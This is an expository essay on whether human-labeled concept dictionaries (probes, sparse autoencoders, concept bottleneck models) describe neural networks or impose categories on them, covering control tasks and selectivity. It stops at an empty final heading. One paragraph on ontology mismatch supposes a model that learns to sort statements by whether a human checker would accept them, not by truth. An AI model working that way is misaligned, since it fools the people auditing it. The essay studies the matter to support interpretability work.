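# Whether human-labeled concept dictionaries describe a model or impose an ontology on it

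## Concepts, labels and dictionaries inside a neural network

Concept-based interpretability research explains neural networks in terms of concepts people already have, such as "sarcasm", "striped" or "bone spur". Researchers collect inputs with and without a concept, look inside the network for a quantity that rises and falls with the concept, and give that quantity the concept's name. A set of these named quantities is called a concept dictionary. A doctor can use one to see in clinical terms what a network computed from an X-ray, and an engineer can use one to look for signs of deception in a language model. However, the quantities usually come from training on data, so they may not group inputs the same way as the human concepts they are named after.

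*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the wider field, distinguishes reverse engineering from concept-based work. In reverse engineering, researchers start from the network's parts and try to work out what each one does. Concept-based work starts from a list of concepts and searches for parts that fit them. The argument for reverse engineering is that networks sometimes solve a problem in a way nobody would have put on the list. The survey cites a small network that learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2) with a Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards.

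### Activations, directions and probes

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. Real lists run to hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose instead that one layer of a tiny language model produces just two, with these values for four sentences:

| Sentence | Sarcastic? | About weather? | Activation | Score along (3, −1) | Score along (1, 2) |
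|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great, another Monday meeting." | yes | no | (3, 1) | 8 | 5 |
| "Oh, wonderful, more rain." | yes | yes | (5, 3) | 12 | 11 |
| "The meeting is on Monday." | no | no | (1, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| "Rain is likely tonight." | no | yes | (1, 4) | −1 | 9 |

The yes and no marks are concept labels. Each activation can be plotted as a point on a graph, and a concept may correspond to a direction on that graph. The sarcastic sentences average (4, 2) and the plain ones average (1, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, −1). A sentence's score along that direction is 3 times its first number minus its second, so the first sentence scores 9 − 1 = 8. Both sarcastic sentences score at least 8 and both plain ones score at most 1, so a cut-off of 5 separates them. The same steps with the weather labels give the direction (1, 2), and a cut-off of 7 separates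 those groups.

Researchers call this simple method difference-in-means. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of methods on two of Google's Gemma language models and found that difference-in-means was among the best at detecting concepts.

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to find the direction whose scores best predict the labels. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many places at once. Training a probe changes the probe's parameters but not the network's. Their probes mostly predicted the same classes the network had learned to predict. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let users define their own concepts. To define "striped", a user collects photographs of striped things and a second set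 of random photographs. A linear classifier separates the network's activations for the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the direction for "striped". In some tests, 30 images from a search engine were enough.

Kim and colleagues point out that the procedure returns a direction even for a random set of images. They therefore refit each concept many times, typically 500, against new random images, and accept it only if its measured effect on the network's output stays consistent.

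Treating a concept as a direction depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts as directions and that a larger value along a direction means more of the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes a weak version, that some concepts are stored this way, from a strong version, that all of them are. The success of probes supports the weak version, but experiments have shown that the strong version is false for some models.

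### Dictionaries with labels and without

Stacking directions on top of one another gives a dictionary, a matrix whose rows are concept directions. For the tiny model it is

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{matrix}\text{sarcasm}\\\text{weather}\end{matrix}$$

The rows can score an activation, as in the table, and they can also rebuild one. The activation of the sarcastic remark about rain, (5, 3), is exactly 1 × (3, −1) + 2 × (1, 2), or one part sarcasm and two parts weather. Dictionaries used in practice are much bigger. *PaCE* (2024) builds one with 40,000 concept directions from more than 1.2 million sentences describing the concepts.

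There are two main ways to choose the rows. The supervised way uses labels. Write $h_n$ for the activation of input $n$, $d_i$ for row $i$, and $c_{n,i}$ for the label, which is 1 if concept $i$ is present in input $n$ and 0 if not. Training looks for the rows that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_n\sum_i \mathrm{BCE}\big(c_{n,i},\;\sigma(d_i\cdot h_n+b_i)\big)$$

Here $d_i\cdot h_n$ is the score from the table, and $b_i$ sets the cut-off. The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the label. Each row is a linear probe, and the sum does not depend on whether the rows together account for the rest of the activation.

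A sparse autoencoder finds its rows without labels. It rebuilds each activation from a few rows at a time, and training minimizes

$$\sum_n\Big(\big\lVert h_n-\sum_i z_{n,i}\,d_i\big\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_i |z_{n,i}|\Big)$$

where $z_{n,i}$ is the amount of row $i$ that goes into rebuilding activation $n$. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is a charge for every unit in use, and $\alpha$ sets the price. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used essentially this form on small language models with 512 or 1,024 numbers per activation. Researchers have since devised other ways to limit the active units, but the general aim is the same. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, stress that the usual objective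 rewards good rebuilding and few active units, and that recovering any particular structure in the model is a separate matter.

In the tiny model, rebuilding (5, 3) from the sarcasm and weather rows takes amounts of 1 and 2, so the sparsity penalty is 3α. A dictionary with a third row, (5, 3), could rebuild it with a single unit at 1, for a penalty of α. If sarcastic remarks about rain are common enough to justify a row, training favors a unit specific to them, although nobody has a label for them. Scaling every row to the same length, as Cunningham and colleagues do, changes the numbers, but the single unit still has the lower penalty.

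Sparse autoencoders are built for dictionaries with more rows than an activation has numbers, such as three rows in a space of two numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have numbers per activation by letting directions overlap, which works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. This would also explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

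This method finds the units first and names them afterward. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe a unit based on passages where it was active, then use only that description to predict the unit's activity on other passages. The unit's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. One unit, described as "legal terms and court case references", scored 0.19. Another, described as responding to actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11, so its description did not help predict its activity. Templeton and colleagues report units for sarcasm and deception, but they caution against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies is different from lying.

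Both methods therefore use human vocabulary, but at different stages. Wu and colleagues explain that sparse autoencoders use language models to label units after training, while supervised methods use them to write the training data. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) argues that the two methods differ only in how they select directions, but adds that unlabeled dictionaries are unstable across training runs.

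### Finished models and built-in dictionaries

Researchers can fit either kind of dictionary to a trained model by freezing the model, recording its activations and training only the dictionary. Wu and colleagues did this with 500 concepts per test and 144 labeled examples per concept. Deleting the dictionary does not change the model's outputs.

Some dictionaries for frozen models mix the two methods. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, a small language model. They reserved one unit for each of six relations, such as a person's birth city, and left 10,000 units free for everything else. They then used labels to train each reserved unit to represent its relation. They take the reserved units as evidence that GPT-2 contains this information in a form a linear method can extract, but they note that the arrangement of one unit per relation comes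 from their training objective and may not be how GPT-2 itself organizes the information. In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine labeled and free units in the same way for image networks.

The other option is to build the dictionary into the model before or during training, so the labels shape the model as it learns. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a language model that has a module of labeled concepts between its main network and its output layer. Their design is based on the older, simpler concept bottleneck model.

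### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gives a simple method for an old idea, which is to predict human concepts first and then use them to predict the answer. One of its tasks is to grade the severity of knee arthritis from an X-ray. The first half of the model, $g$, turns the X-ray $x$ into ten numbers, one for each clinical concept, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The second half, $f$, computes the grade $y$ from those ten numbers alone.

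Training such a model involves reducing two kinds of error. The concept loss measures how far the ten numbers are from the concept labels, and the task loss measures how far the predicted grade is from the true one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses.

Independent training fits the halves separately. The first half learns to predict the concept labels from X-rays, and the second half learns to predict the grade from the true labels. Only at test time does the second half receive predicted concepts, with errors of a kind it never met in training. Sequential training fits the first half in the same way but then trains the second half on the first half's predictions, errors included. Joint training fits both halves at once by minimizing

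$$\sum_n\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_n)),\,y_n\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_n),\,c_{n,j}\big)\Big]$$

where $L_Y$ is the task loss, $L_C$ the concept loss and $\lambda$ the weight on the concepts. As $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero the labels drop out and an ordinary model remains. As it grows very large, joint training turns into sequential training.

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) attributes the strongest alignment between concepts and human meanings to independent training. Independent and sequential training fit the first half of the model, which predicts concepts from the input, in the same way. Any advantage of independent over sequential training must therefore come from the second half, which predicts the task output from the concepts. Joint training differs more because the task loss also changes the concept units, and can push them to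 carry extra information that helps with the task but that the concept label does not cover.

In a second task, naming the species of a bird from a photograph, joint training had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for an ordinary model without concepts. On the X-rays, all three bottleneck models did about as well as the ordinary model or slightly better. But when Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 there, the concept units, while keeping their clinical names, drifted so far from what those names meant that replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

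They also trained linear probes on the ordinary models, to see whether the same concepts were there anyway. The probes' average concept error was 0.68 on the X-rays, against 0.53 for the bottleneck models, and 9% on the birds, against 3%. So ordinary training had produced something close to these concepts, though in a rougher form than training on the labels did. (A linear probe can also miss information that a network stores in some other way, so part of the gap may be the probe's.)

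### Where the labels come from

The supervised methods described here depend on labels that people supply. In the X-ray study, radiologists supplied them. Radiologists use the same ten concepts when they assign the grade, so the list suited the task unusually well. The bird labels came from an existing dataset of 11,788 photographs with 112 yes-or-no attributes. These labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". The cleaned labels depend only on the species, so a unit could match one perfectly by tracking the species instead of what the photograph shows. In an earlier project, crowd workers compared pairs of examples and proposed concepts that distinguished them. Researchers then used these concepts to train models for tasks such as separating honest reviews from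 deceptive ones.

Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, name the cost of hand labeling as the main obstacle to using supervised concepts at scale. Language models increasingly do the labeling instead, and sometimes they supply the vocabulary too. The pipeline in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) queries a language model six times about each class of image and gets about 26 candidate concepts per class, of which about 17 remain after filtering. Wu and colleagues had a language model write their positive examples, at less than a hundredth of a cent each.

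How often a language model's labels agree with human ones depends on which texts are compared. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four people labeled several hundred short texts for "ambition" or "envy", and a language model matched their labels 92% of the time for both concepts. However, the researchers had already removed the texts without a clear human verdict, which are the ones where a word like "envy" is hardest to apply.

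The largest effort so far was made for Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks and had a language model tag each one, which produced about 500 million tags. They merged these into a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained another model to apply the library to a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens. People could check only a tiny fraction of the resulting labels by hand, and Madsen and colleagues warn that a language model can write a fluent label for a group of texts with nothing coherent in common.

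Suppose one of these methods gives us a unit named "sarcasm" that fires on sarcastic text. Have the researchers described the model or fitted a category to it?

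## What it means to describe a model and what it means to impose categories on it

A unit that fires on sarcastic text shows that some activations vary with sarcasm, but this alone doesn't show that the model itself sorts text by sarcasm. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, borrows three conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

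Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. Harding points out that this explanation makes sense only if something inside BERT marks words as nouns or verbs, BERT uses those marks to classify sentences as grammatical or not, and it marked "waltzes" wrongly.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to Harding's on information and use but drops the one on error. It also objects that Harding ties each claim to a particular task, which makes the claims less general. That tie seems useful for a concept dictionary, because a unit for sarcasm may affect how a model writes a reply but not how it counts words.

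A human label also fixes where a concept begins and ends, so a definition of description needs a condition about boundaries. A labeled unit describes a model, over some range of inputs, if three things are true:

- The activations carry information about whether the concept is present.
- The model uses that information to produce its output.
- The model's treatment of inputs changes where the label changes from yes to no, and not somewhere else.

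Researchers impose a category on a model when the category appears in their report because of the labels, not because of how the model sorted inputs without those labels.

### Misreading and reshaping

Imposition can take two forms. One is misreading, in which researchers leave the model unchanged but describe it in categories it does not use. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example in which a probe predicts each word's grammatical category from a language model's activations, and the researchers conclude that the model encodes grammatical category. But the activations also identify the word itself, and most words belong mainly to one category. The probe could succeed by learning that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, even if the model never groups nouns together.

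Reshaping happens when training on the labels changes the model. A description that uses those labels may then be true because the training made it true. Researchers at Guide Labs, the company that built Steerling-8B, deliberately reshape their models. They argue that a model trained without labeled targets will develop whatever internal structure best serves its main task, and that labels have the most influence when used from the start of training. They also use the same concept library for every model they train, so that explanations of different models share one vocabulary.

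Labels can therefore describe a reshaped model, because training on them gave the model the category. Researchers cannot infer that a model trained without the labels would have the category too. Reshaping can also fail, as it did in the X-ray study when the labels carried very little weight. The units' clinical names were then misleading, even though the labels had helped to train the model.

### The argument that labels impose

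The case against labeled dictionaries has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers fixed the labels before they looked at the model.
2. A flexible enough fitting method succeeds with many different sets of categories.
3. So a good fit does not show that the chosen set is the model's own.

The claim about timing is mostly correct. Guide Labs' pipeline writes a name and description for each concept before any model exists. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, explains why this matters through the example of a method that matches neurons in an image network to a fixed list of concepts. If a neuron responds to something that is not on the list, the method cannot find it. Räz connects this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best hypothesis in a limited set may still be false. But choosing a list in advance does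 not by itself make it wrong. The radiologists also chose their ten concepts in advance, and probes found rough versions of them in ordinary networks.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) supports the claim about flexible fitting with a proof about causal abstraction. In this method, researchers write down a simple algorithm, match its steps to parts of a network, then change one of those parts and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The matching relies on a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The paper proves that if this function can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm.

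One test used a task in which a language model has to finish a sentence like "Anna and Tom were at the shop, and Tom handed the bag to" with the right name. With a flexible translation, language models with random weights behaved as the algorithm predicted in 100% of the interventions. These models had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the translation. This suggests that interventions alone cannot settle the question.

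The proof does not work if the translation must be linear. Most concept dictionaries are linear, so they avoid the worst of the problem, but requiring linearity makes sense only to the extent that the linear representation hypothesis holds. Linear probes are also quite flexible when examples are scarce. A probe with 1,000 inputs can split 1,001 training examples into any two groups, unless the points are arranged in an unusual way. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on new examples, which catches random groupings but not strange ones that are systematic.

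So the argument works, but it shows only that a good fit is weak evidence that a category belongs to the model. It gives no reason to think the category doesn't belong.

### The thermometer reply

The obvious reply is that every description needs some vocabulary. People settled on the Celsius scale before anyone measured the water in a particular kettle, but we don't think a thermometer imposes temperature on the water. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) draws on a philosophical tradition in which thermometers carry information about temperature as smoke carries information about fire. It argues that if representing something means carrying information about it, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world.

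*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise way to tell a harmless choice of words from a mistake. For example, a function might take two numbers about a picture of a digit, each 0 or 1, and return a third. Someone translates the inputs as "the digit is one" and "the digit is red", and the output as "the digit is even". For the input (0, 0) the function returns 1, which translates as "even". A person can also translate the input first, into "not one, not red", and then work out whether the digit is even. The function is interpretable to that person if both routes give the same answer for every input.

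Replacing "one" with the Latin "unum" makes no difference to this test. Translating both 0 and 1 as "one" breaks it, because the person can no longer tell apart inputs that the function treats differently. So people can choose their words but not which inputs to group together. The test also depends on who is translating. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) notes that a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation that would be gibberish to a patient. It adds that a concept's label can be familiar even when the user does not share its meaning.

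The thermometer comparison leaves out why people trust thermometers. Temperature predicts many things that were not used to calibrate the instrument, such as whether ice will melt in water or which way heat will flow between two touching objects. So far, a unit trained on sarcasm labels has predicted only other sarcasm labels.

This suggests that people who think the sarcasm unit describes the model should be able to use it to predict the model's behavior in situations that weren't used to fit the unit, including when someone changes the unit's value. People who think it is a misreading need to do more than point out that humans wrote the labels. They could show that the model does not use the unit, or find another category that agrees with the label on the training examples and predicts the model's behavior better. Anyone who claims that the labels reshaped the model needs to compare it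 with a similar model trained without them.

### A gerrymandered category

An arbitrary category is a good test of these definitions. Suppose every text has a time stamp, and a researcher labels as "positive" all sarcastic texts posted before noon and all sincere texts posted after noon. Suppose one layer of a tiny model produces three numbers. The first is 1 for sarcastic text and −1 for sincere text. The second is 1 for text posted before noon and −1 for text posted after noon. The third is 1 for sarcastic text posted before noon and 0 otherwise, perhaps because such texts were common in the training data.

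| Text | Activation | In the category? | Score along (−1, −1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, morning | (1, 1, 1) | yes | 2 |
| Sincere, afternoon | (−1, −1, 0) | yes | 2 |
| Sarcastic, afternoon | (1, −1, 0) | no | 0 |
| Sincere, morning | (−1, 1, 0) | no | 0 |

A cut-off of 1 correctly sorts texts of all four kinds, including new texts. Without the third number, no linear probe could sort them, but a probe that can multiply the first two numbers still could. So the activations carry information about the category, although nobody would call the category one of the model's concepts.

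A crude test of use can wrongly suggest that the model uses the researcher's category. Suppose the model answers sarcastic posts with a joke and relies only on the first number to do it. Moving an activation along (−1, −1, 4) lowers the first number, so a big enough push stops the joke even though the model uses only sarcasm.

A better test is to fit the probe in one condition and try it in another. Using only the morning texts, subtracting the sincere activation from the sarcastic one gives the direction (2, 0, 1). The sarcastic text scores 3 along this direction and the sincere one scores −2, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates them. In the afternoon, the sarcastic text scores 2 and the sincere one −2, so the probe still detects sarcasm correctly in both cases. But it misclassifies both texts under the researcher's category, because membership in that category has flipped.

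Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied this kind of test to real models. They had language models play a game with four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq". For each word, the player chooses left or right and receives either a reward or nothing. The game switches without warning between two hidden contexts, and each switch reverses all the correct answers. A player who notices the switch after one mistake can reverse every answer at once.

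Zeng and Wang averaged the activations for each combination of context, response and outcome, which gave eight points. There are 35 ways to divide eight points into two groups of four, and only four of them matched the categories they had named: context, response, outcome and pair of words. In sessions where a model worked out the switch, probes could read context, response and outcome more accurately than in other sessions. When the probes were tested in conditions absent from their training data, the improvement was clearest for context, at 0.09. Context is also what a player must keep track of to reverse all the answers, so this is some evidence that the category belongs to the models.

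The game also shows that a category can be natural even when its definition is clumsy. The words that call for "left" in one context call for "right" in the other. Someone who thought in terms of contexts and responses would have to describe a pair of words as "left in the first context or right in the second", which sounds as contrived as the category "sarcasm before noon". But the models distinguished individual words almost perfectly in both contexts. Whether a category is gerrymandered depends on how the model treats its members, and the wording of the definition is a poor guide to that.

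Zeng and Wang then reshaped models by training them to keep the directions for context, response and outcome the same across conditions, without training them to predict the text of the game. The share of sessions in which models identified the switch rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Training on people's categories changed how the models played as well as what a probe could read.

### Guide Labs' five conditions

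The Guide Labs researchers define a concept as a pair consisting of a variable that the model computes with and a "semantic card" that describes the variable for human readers. They list five conditions that an explanation in terms of such concepts should meet.

Three of the conditions concern the variable and together make up causal faithfulness. Nativeness means that the variable is part of the computation that produces the output. Agreement means that the explanation correctly predicts, within a stated tolerance, how much the output will change when someone changes the variable. Validity means that the model's training prepared it for that kind of change, for instance because the new value lies within the variable's usual range.

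The other two, interpretation and coverage, make up semantic faithfulness. Interpretation means the card accurately describes what the variable encodes. Coverage means the named variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Suppose a model gives the next word "rain" a score of 5, made up of 2 from a weather concept, 1.5 from a sarcasm concept and 1.5 that belongs to no concept. The explanation predicts that removing the weather concept will lower the score by 2. If the score falls by 1.9, the prediction is off by 0.1, which counts as agreement if the tolerance is 0.1 or more. The two concepts supply 3.5 of the 5 points, so coverage is 70%.

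An explanation can have one kind of faithfulness without the other. The Guide Labs researchers imagine a variable whose card is labeled "sports" but which also carries hidden information about gender. The explanation may perfectly predict the effect of changing the variable, so the causal conditions hold, while the card omits part of what the variable encodes. Comparing the variable with its sports labels may not reveal this omission. The definition of a clean representation used by Marconato and colleagues suggests a better check, which is to hold one factor fixed, change everything else and see whether the variable's value changes.

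If a model computes its scores by adding up contributions from its concepts, as in the example, agreement is exact by construction. This is a real advantage over probes, but it says nothing about the words on the cards. Someone could swap the cards for "sports" and "weather" and all three causal conditions would still hold. Most of the dispute over imposition is therefore about semantic faithfulness, which no architecture can guarantee. The conditions are also silent on where a category came from. And they cover only the variables that the explanation mentions, so the layers before those variables may sort inputs in some quite different way. (Guide Labs built Steerling-8B to meet these conditions.)

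### Ontology mismatch

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, call the underlying worry "ontology mismatch." An ontology is the set of categories a person or model uses to sort the world, and a mismatch occurs when a model's categories differ from people's. Suppose people label statements as true or false, while a model sorts them by whether a human checker would accept them. The two methods agree on nearly every example but differ on falsehoods that would fool the checker, which is where a correct label matters most for a safety audit.

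*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts. It proposes inventing words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise defines "concept" broadly enough to include those with no natural description in human terms, and notes that most research has looked only at concepts that have one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that people could describe most of a sparse autoencoder's hierarchy in human terms, but that most of the human hierarchy was missing from the autoencoder.

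Examples alone may not reveal which category a model has. Räz points out that where people see a plane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes its links to other concepts (a cat is an animal and usually has fur). Labels give only part of the extension. When a unit and a label disagree about an input, the model may be misapplying the human concept or correctly applying a different one. A single disagreement cannot show which is happening, but a pattern of them might.

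A network may also have no ontology in the relevant sense. Harding leaves open the possibility that all talk of what models represent is misleading, and that the only good explanations of their behavior are about raw numbers or about inputs and outputs. Every concept label would then misdescribe the model, however well it fit. More likely, only some labels describe a given model, in which case researchers have to check each one.

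The definition of description requires that the concept be readable and that the model use it. A card can be inaccurate either because the unit carries something extra or because its boundaries lie elsewhere, and those faults need different tests. Finally, a dictionary can be right about every concept it names and still leave out something important. That makes five questions to ask about a labeled unit and the list it belongs to:

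| Question | How a unit named "sarcasm", or its dictionary, could fail |
|---|---|
| Can researchers read the concept from the activations? | The unit separates sarcastic from sincere text no better than the same method separates arbitrary groups. |
| Does the model use it? | Removing the information leaves the model's replies to sarcastic remarks unchanged. |
| Does the unit carry anything else? | Its value also depends on the writer's age, and the model makes use of that. |
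| Is the list of concepts complete? | The replies depend on how well the speakers know each other, which no label covers. |
| Do the boundaries match? | The model treats deadpan sarcasm as sincere and sincere exaggeration as sarcastic. |

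## Whether a concept can be read from the activations: probes and selectivity

Suppose a probe uses a language model's activations to tell sarcastic text from sincere text, with 97% accuracy on texts it wasn't trained on. That accuracy doesn't show whether the activations themselves separate the two kinds of text or, as in the earlier example of nouns and verbs, only identify the words, with the probe doing the sorting.

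*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much sorting a probe can do by itself. It compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, whereas Alain and Bengio had compared them to thermometers.

### Control tasks

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. To build the control task, they take every distinct word in the corpus and draw a random tag for it, using the frequencies of the real tags. Every occurrence of the word then gets that tag, whatever the sentence:

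| Word in context | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| They **run** daily | verb | adjective |
| A morning **run** | noun | adjective |
| The **cat** slept | noun | preposition |
| A **cat** hissed | noun | preposition |

Researchers train one probe on the real tags and another of the same design on the control tags, using the same activations. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy on the real tags minus the second's accuracy on the control tags.

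Grammar doesn't help predict the control tags, so a probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorize that word's tag. Because "cat" keeps the same tag in the test sentences, memorizing the tags also helps the probe label new text. Control accuracy therefore measures how well the probe can learn an arbitrary assignment from these activations.

Suppose probe A scores 97% on the real tags and 71% on the control tags, so its selectivity is 26 points. Probe B scores 97% and 92%, so its selectivity is 5 points. Probe B can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97% is weak evidence that the activations are organized by part of speech. Probe A does much better with real tags than with arbitrary ones, so the real tags must fit the activations better. But 71% is still high for meaningless categories, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude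 that the model encodes them.

These numbers are close to the real results. Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a language model from 2018, on about 40,000 sentences. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on control tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A multilayer probe, which passes the activations through 1,000 units before predicting, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Compared with the linear probe, it gained a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 21 points on the control tags. Cutting its 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, a common precaution that switches off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

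The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined one signal for proper nouns with another for words that look plural. If they are right, the probe itself created a distinction that seemed to be in the model.

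Selectivity can also change how researchers compare parts of a model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes use it as a shortcut to predict the part-of-speech tag. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

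### Random labels that do not repeat

The control works because words repeat. Suppose a researcher instead draws a new random label for every input. Nothing a probe learns from the training inputs can then help it with the held-out ones. With $K$ equally likely labels, any probe will be right $1/K$ of the time on average, so

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{real accuracy}-\frac{1}{K}$$

This is just accuracy above chance. It is the same for a tiny probe and for one that memorizes every training example, so it doesn't measure the probe's capacity, which Hewitt and Liang designed the control to measure.

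Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, make this mistake. They trained linear probes on five versions of a model that answers questions about images, using 191 multiple-choice questions from V\*Bench, a test of visual search in cluttered scenes. The probes predicted the answer letter, A to D. For the control, they cite Hewitt and Liang but gave each question its own random letter. They scored each question with a probe that was not trained on it. They report a selectivity above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer and conclude that probe capacity cannot explain the result.

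But each activation has 2,048 numbers and each probe was trained on about 153 questions, so these probes could fit almost any set of letters on their training data. The control accuracy would still be near 25%. The real accuracies were 48.7% to 69.1%, and subtracting 25 percentage points gives roughly the selectivity in the paper.

The random letters also don't match the frequencies of the correct answers. The correct answer is A for 71 of the 191 questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23, so always answering A scores 37%. At the answer position, the probes beat that baseline by 12 to 32 points. The answer does seem to be readable there, but by a smaller margin than the selectivity suggests. Hewitt and Liang avoid this problem by drawing their random tags at the frequencies of the real tags.

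Other recent papers interpret similar controls the same way. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles the labels of a three-way task for 13 language models, gets an average accuracy of 33.2%, and concludes that the probe was not "simply separating arbitrary classes". *To See or To Please* (2026) gives random yes-or-no labels to 1,000 inputs and takes chance accuracy in every layer as evidence that the probe would not separate just any two groups. Any probe would have produced these results. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) also calls shuffled labels a Hewitt and Liang control task, although it notes that held-out accuracy should stay at chance. The confusion may come partly from loose summaries such as the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which recommends control tasks but describes them as assigning random labels to inputs, without mentioning that each word keeps its label.

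Shuffling labels is a proper way to check whether a result could be luck. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) shuffles patients' diagnoses 100 times and refits the probe each time, scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, the real score was 0.860 and the shuffled scores averaged 0.507, with a p-value of about 0.01. For telling Alzheimer's from another dementia, the real score of 0.670 looked well above chance, but the shuffled scores varied so much that the p-value was about 0.10, which is a good reason to doubt the score. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) accurately says that shuffled labels test whether held-out accuracy depends on the match between labels and activations, and not just on how common each label is or how researchers fit the probe.

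Researchers can adapt the original control to tasks without word labels if they find something else that repeats. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied single activations from the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer at once, and labeled each activation by whether the model then answered correctly. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by relying on position alone. To test for this, they gave each position a random label that stayed the same for every question in a task. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, the control probes averaged 0.615 for a Llama model and 0.599 for a Qwen model, so position was partly readable. The probes trained on correctness averaged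 0.836 and 0.796.

They also ran a control that shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate, so a probe can still learn that early positions succeed more often, but not which questions succeed. These control probes scored 0.552 and 0.532. On one task, in which the Qwen model judged causes, the real probe scored only 0.524, slightly below the control with a random label for each position.

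A control can also overturn a finding. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether probes could read the color of an object from six language models. Multilayer probes put the correct answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time, but the control probes did about as well or better. On one Llama model, the control probe scored 88.2% and the real probe 82.4%. The task has only about eight colors, so a probe can succeed by learning the list. The paper rejects all six results.

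### Trained and untrained networks

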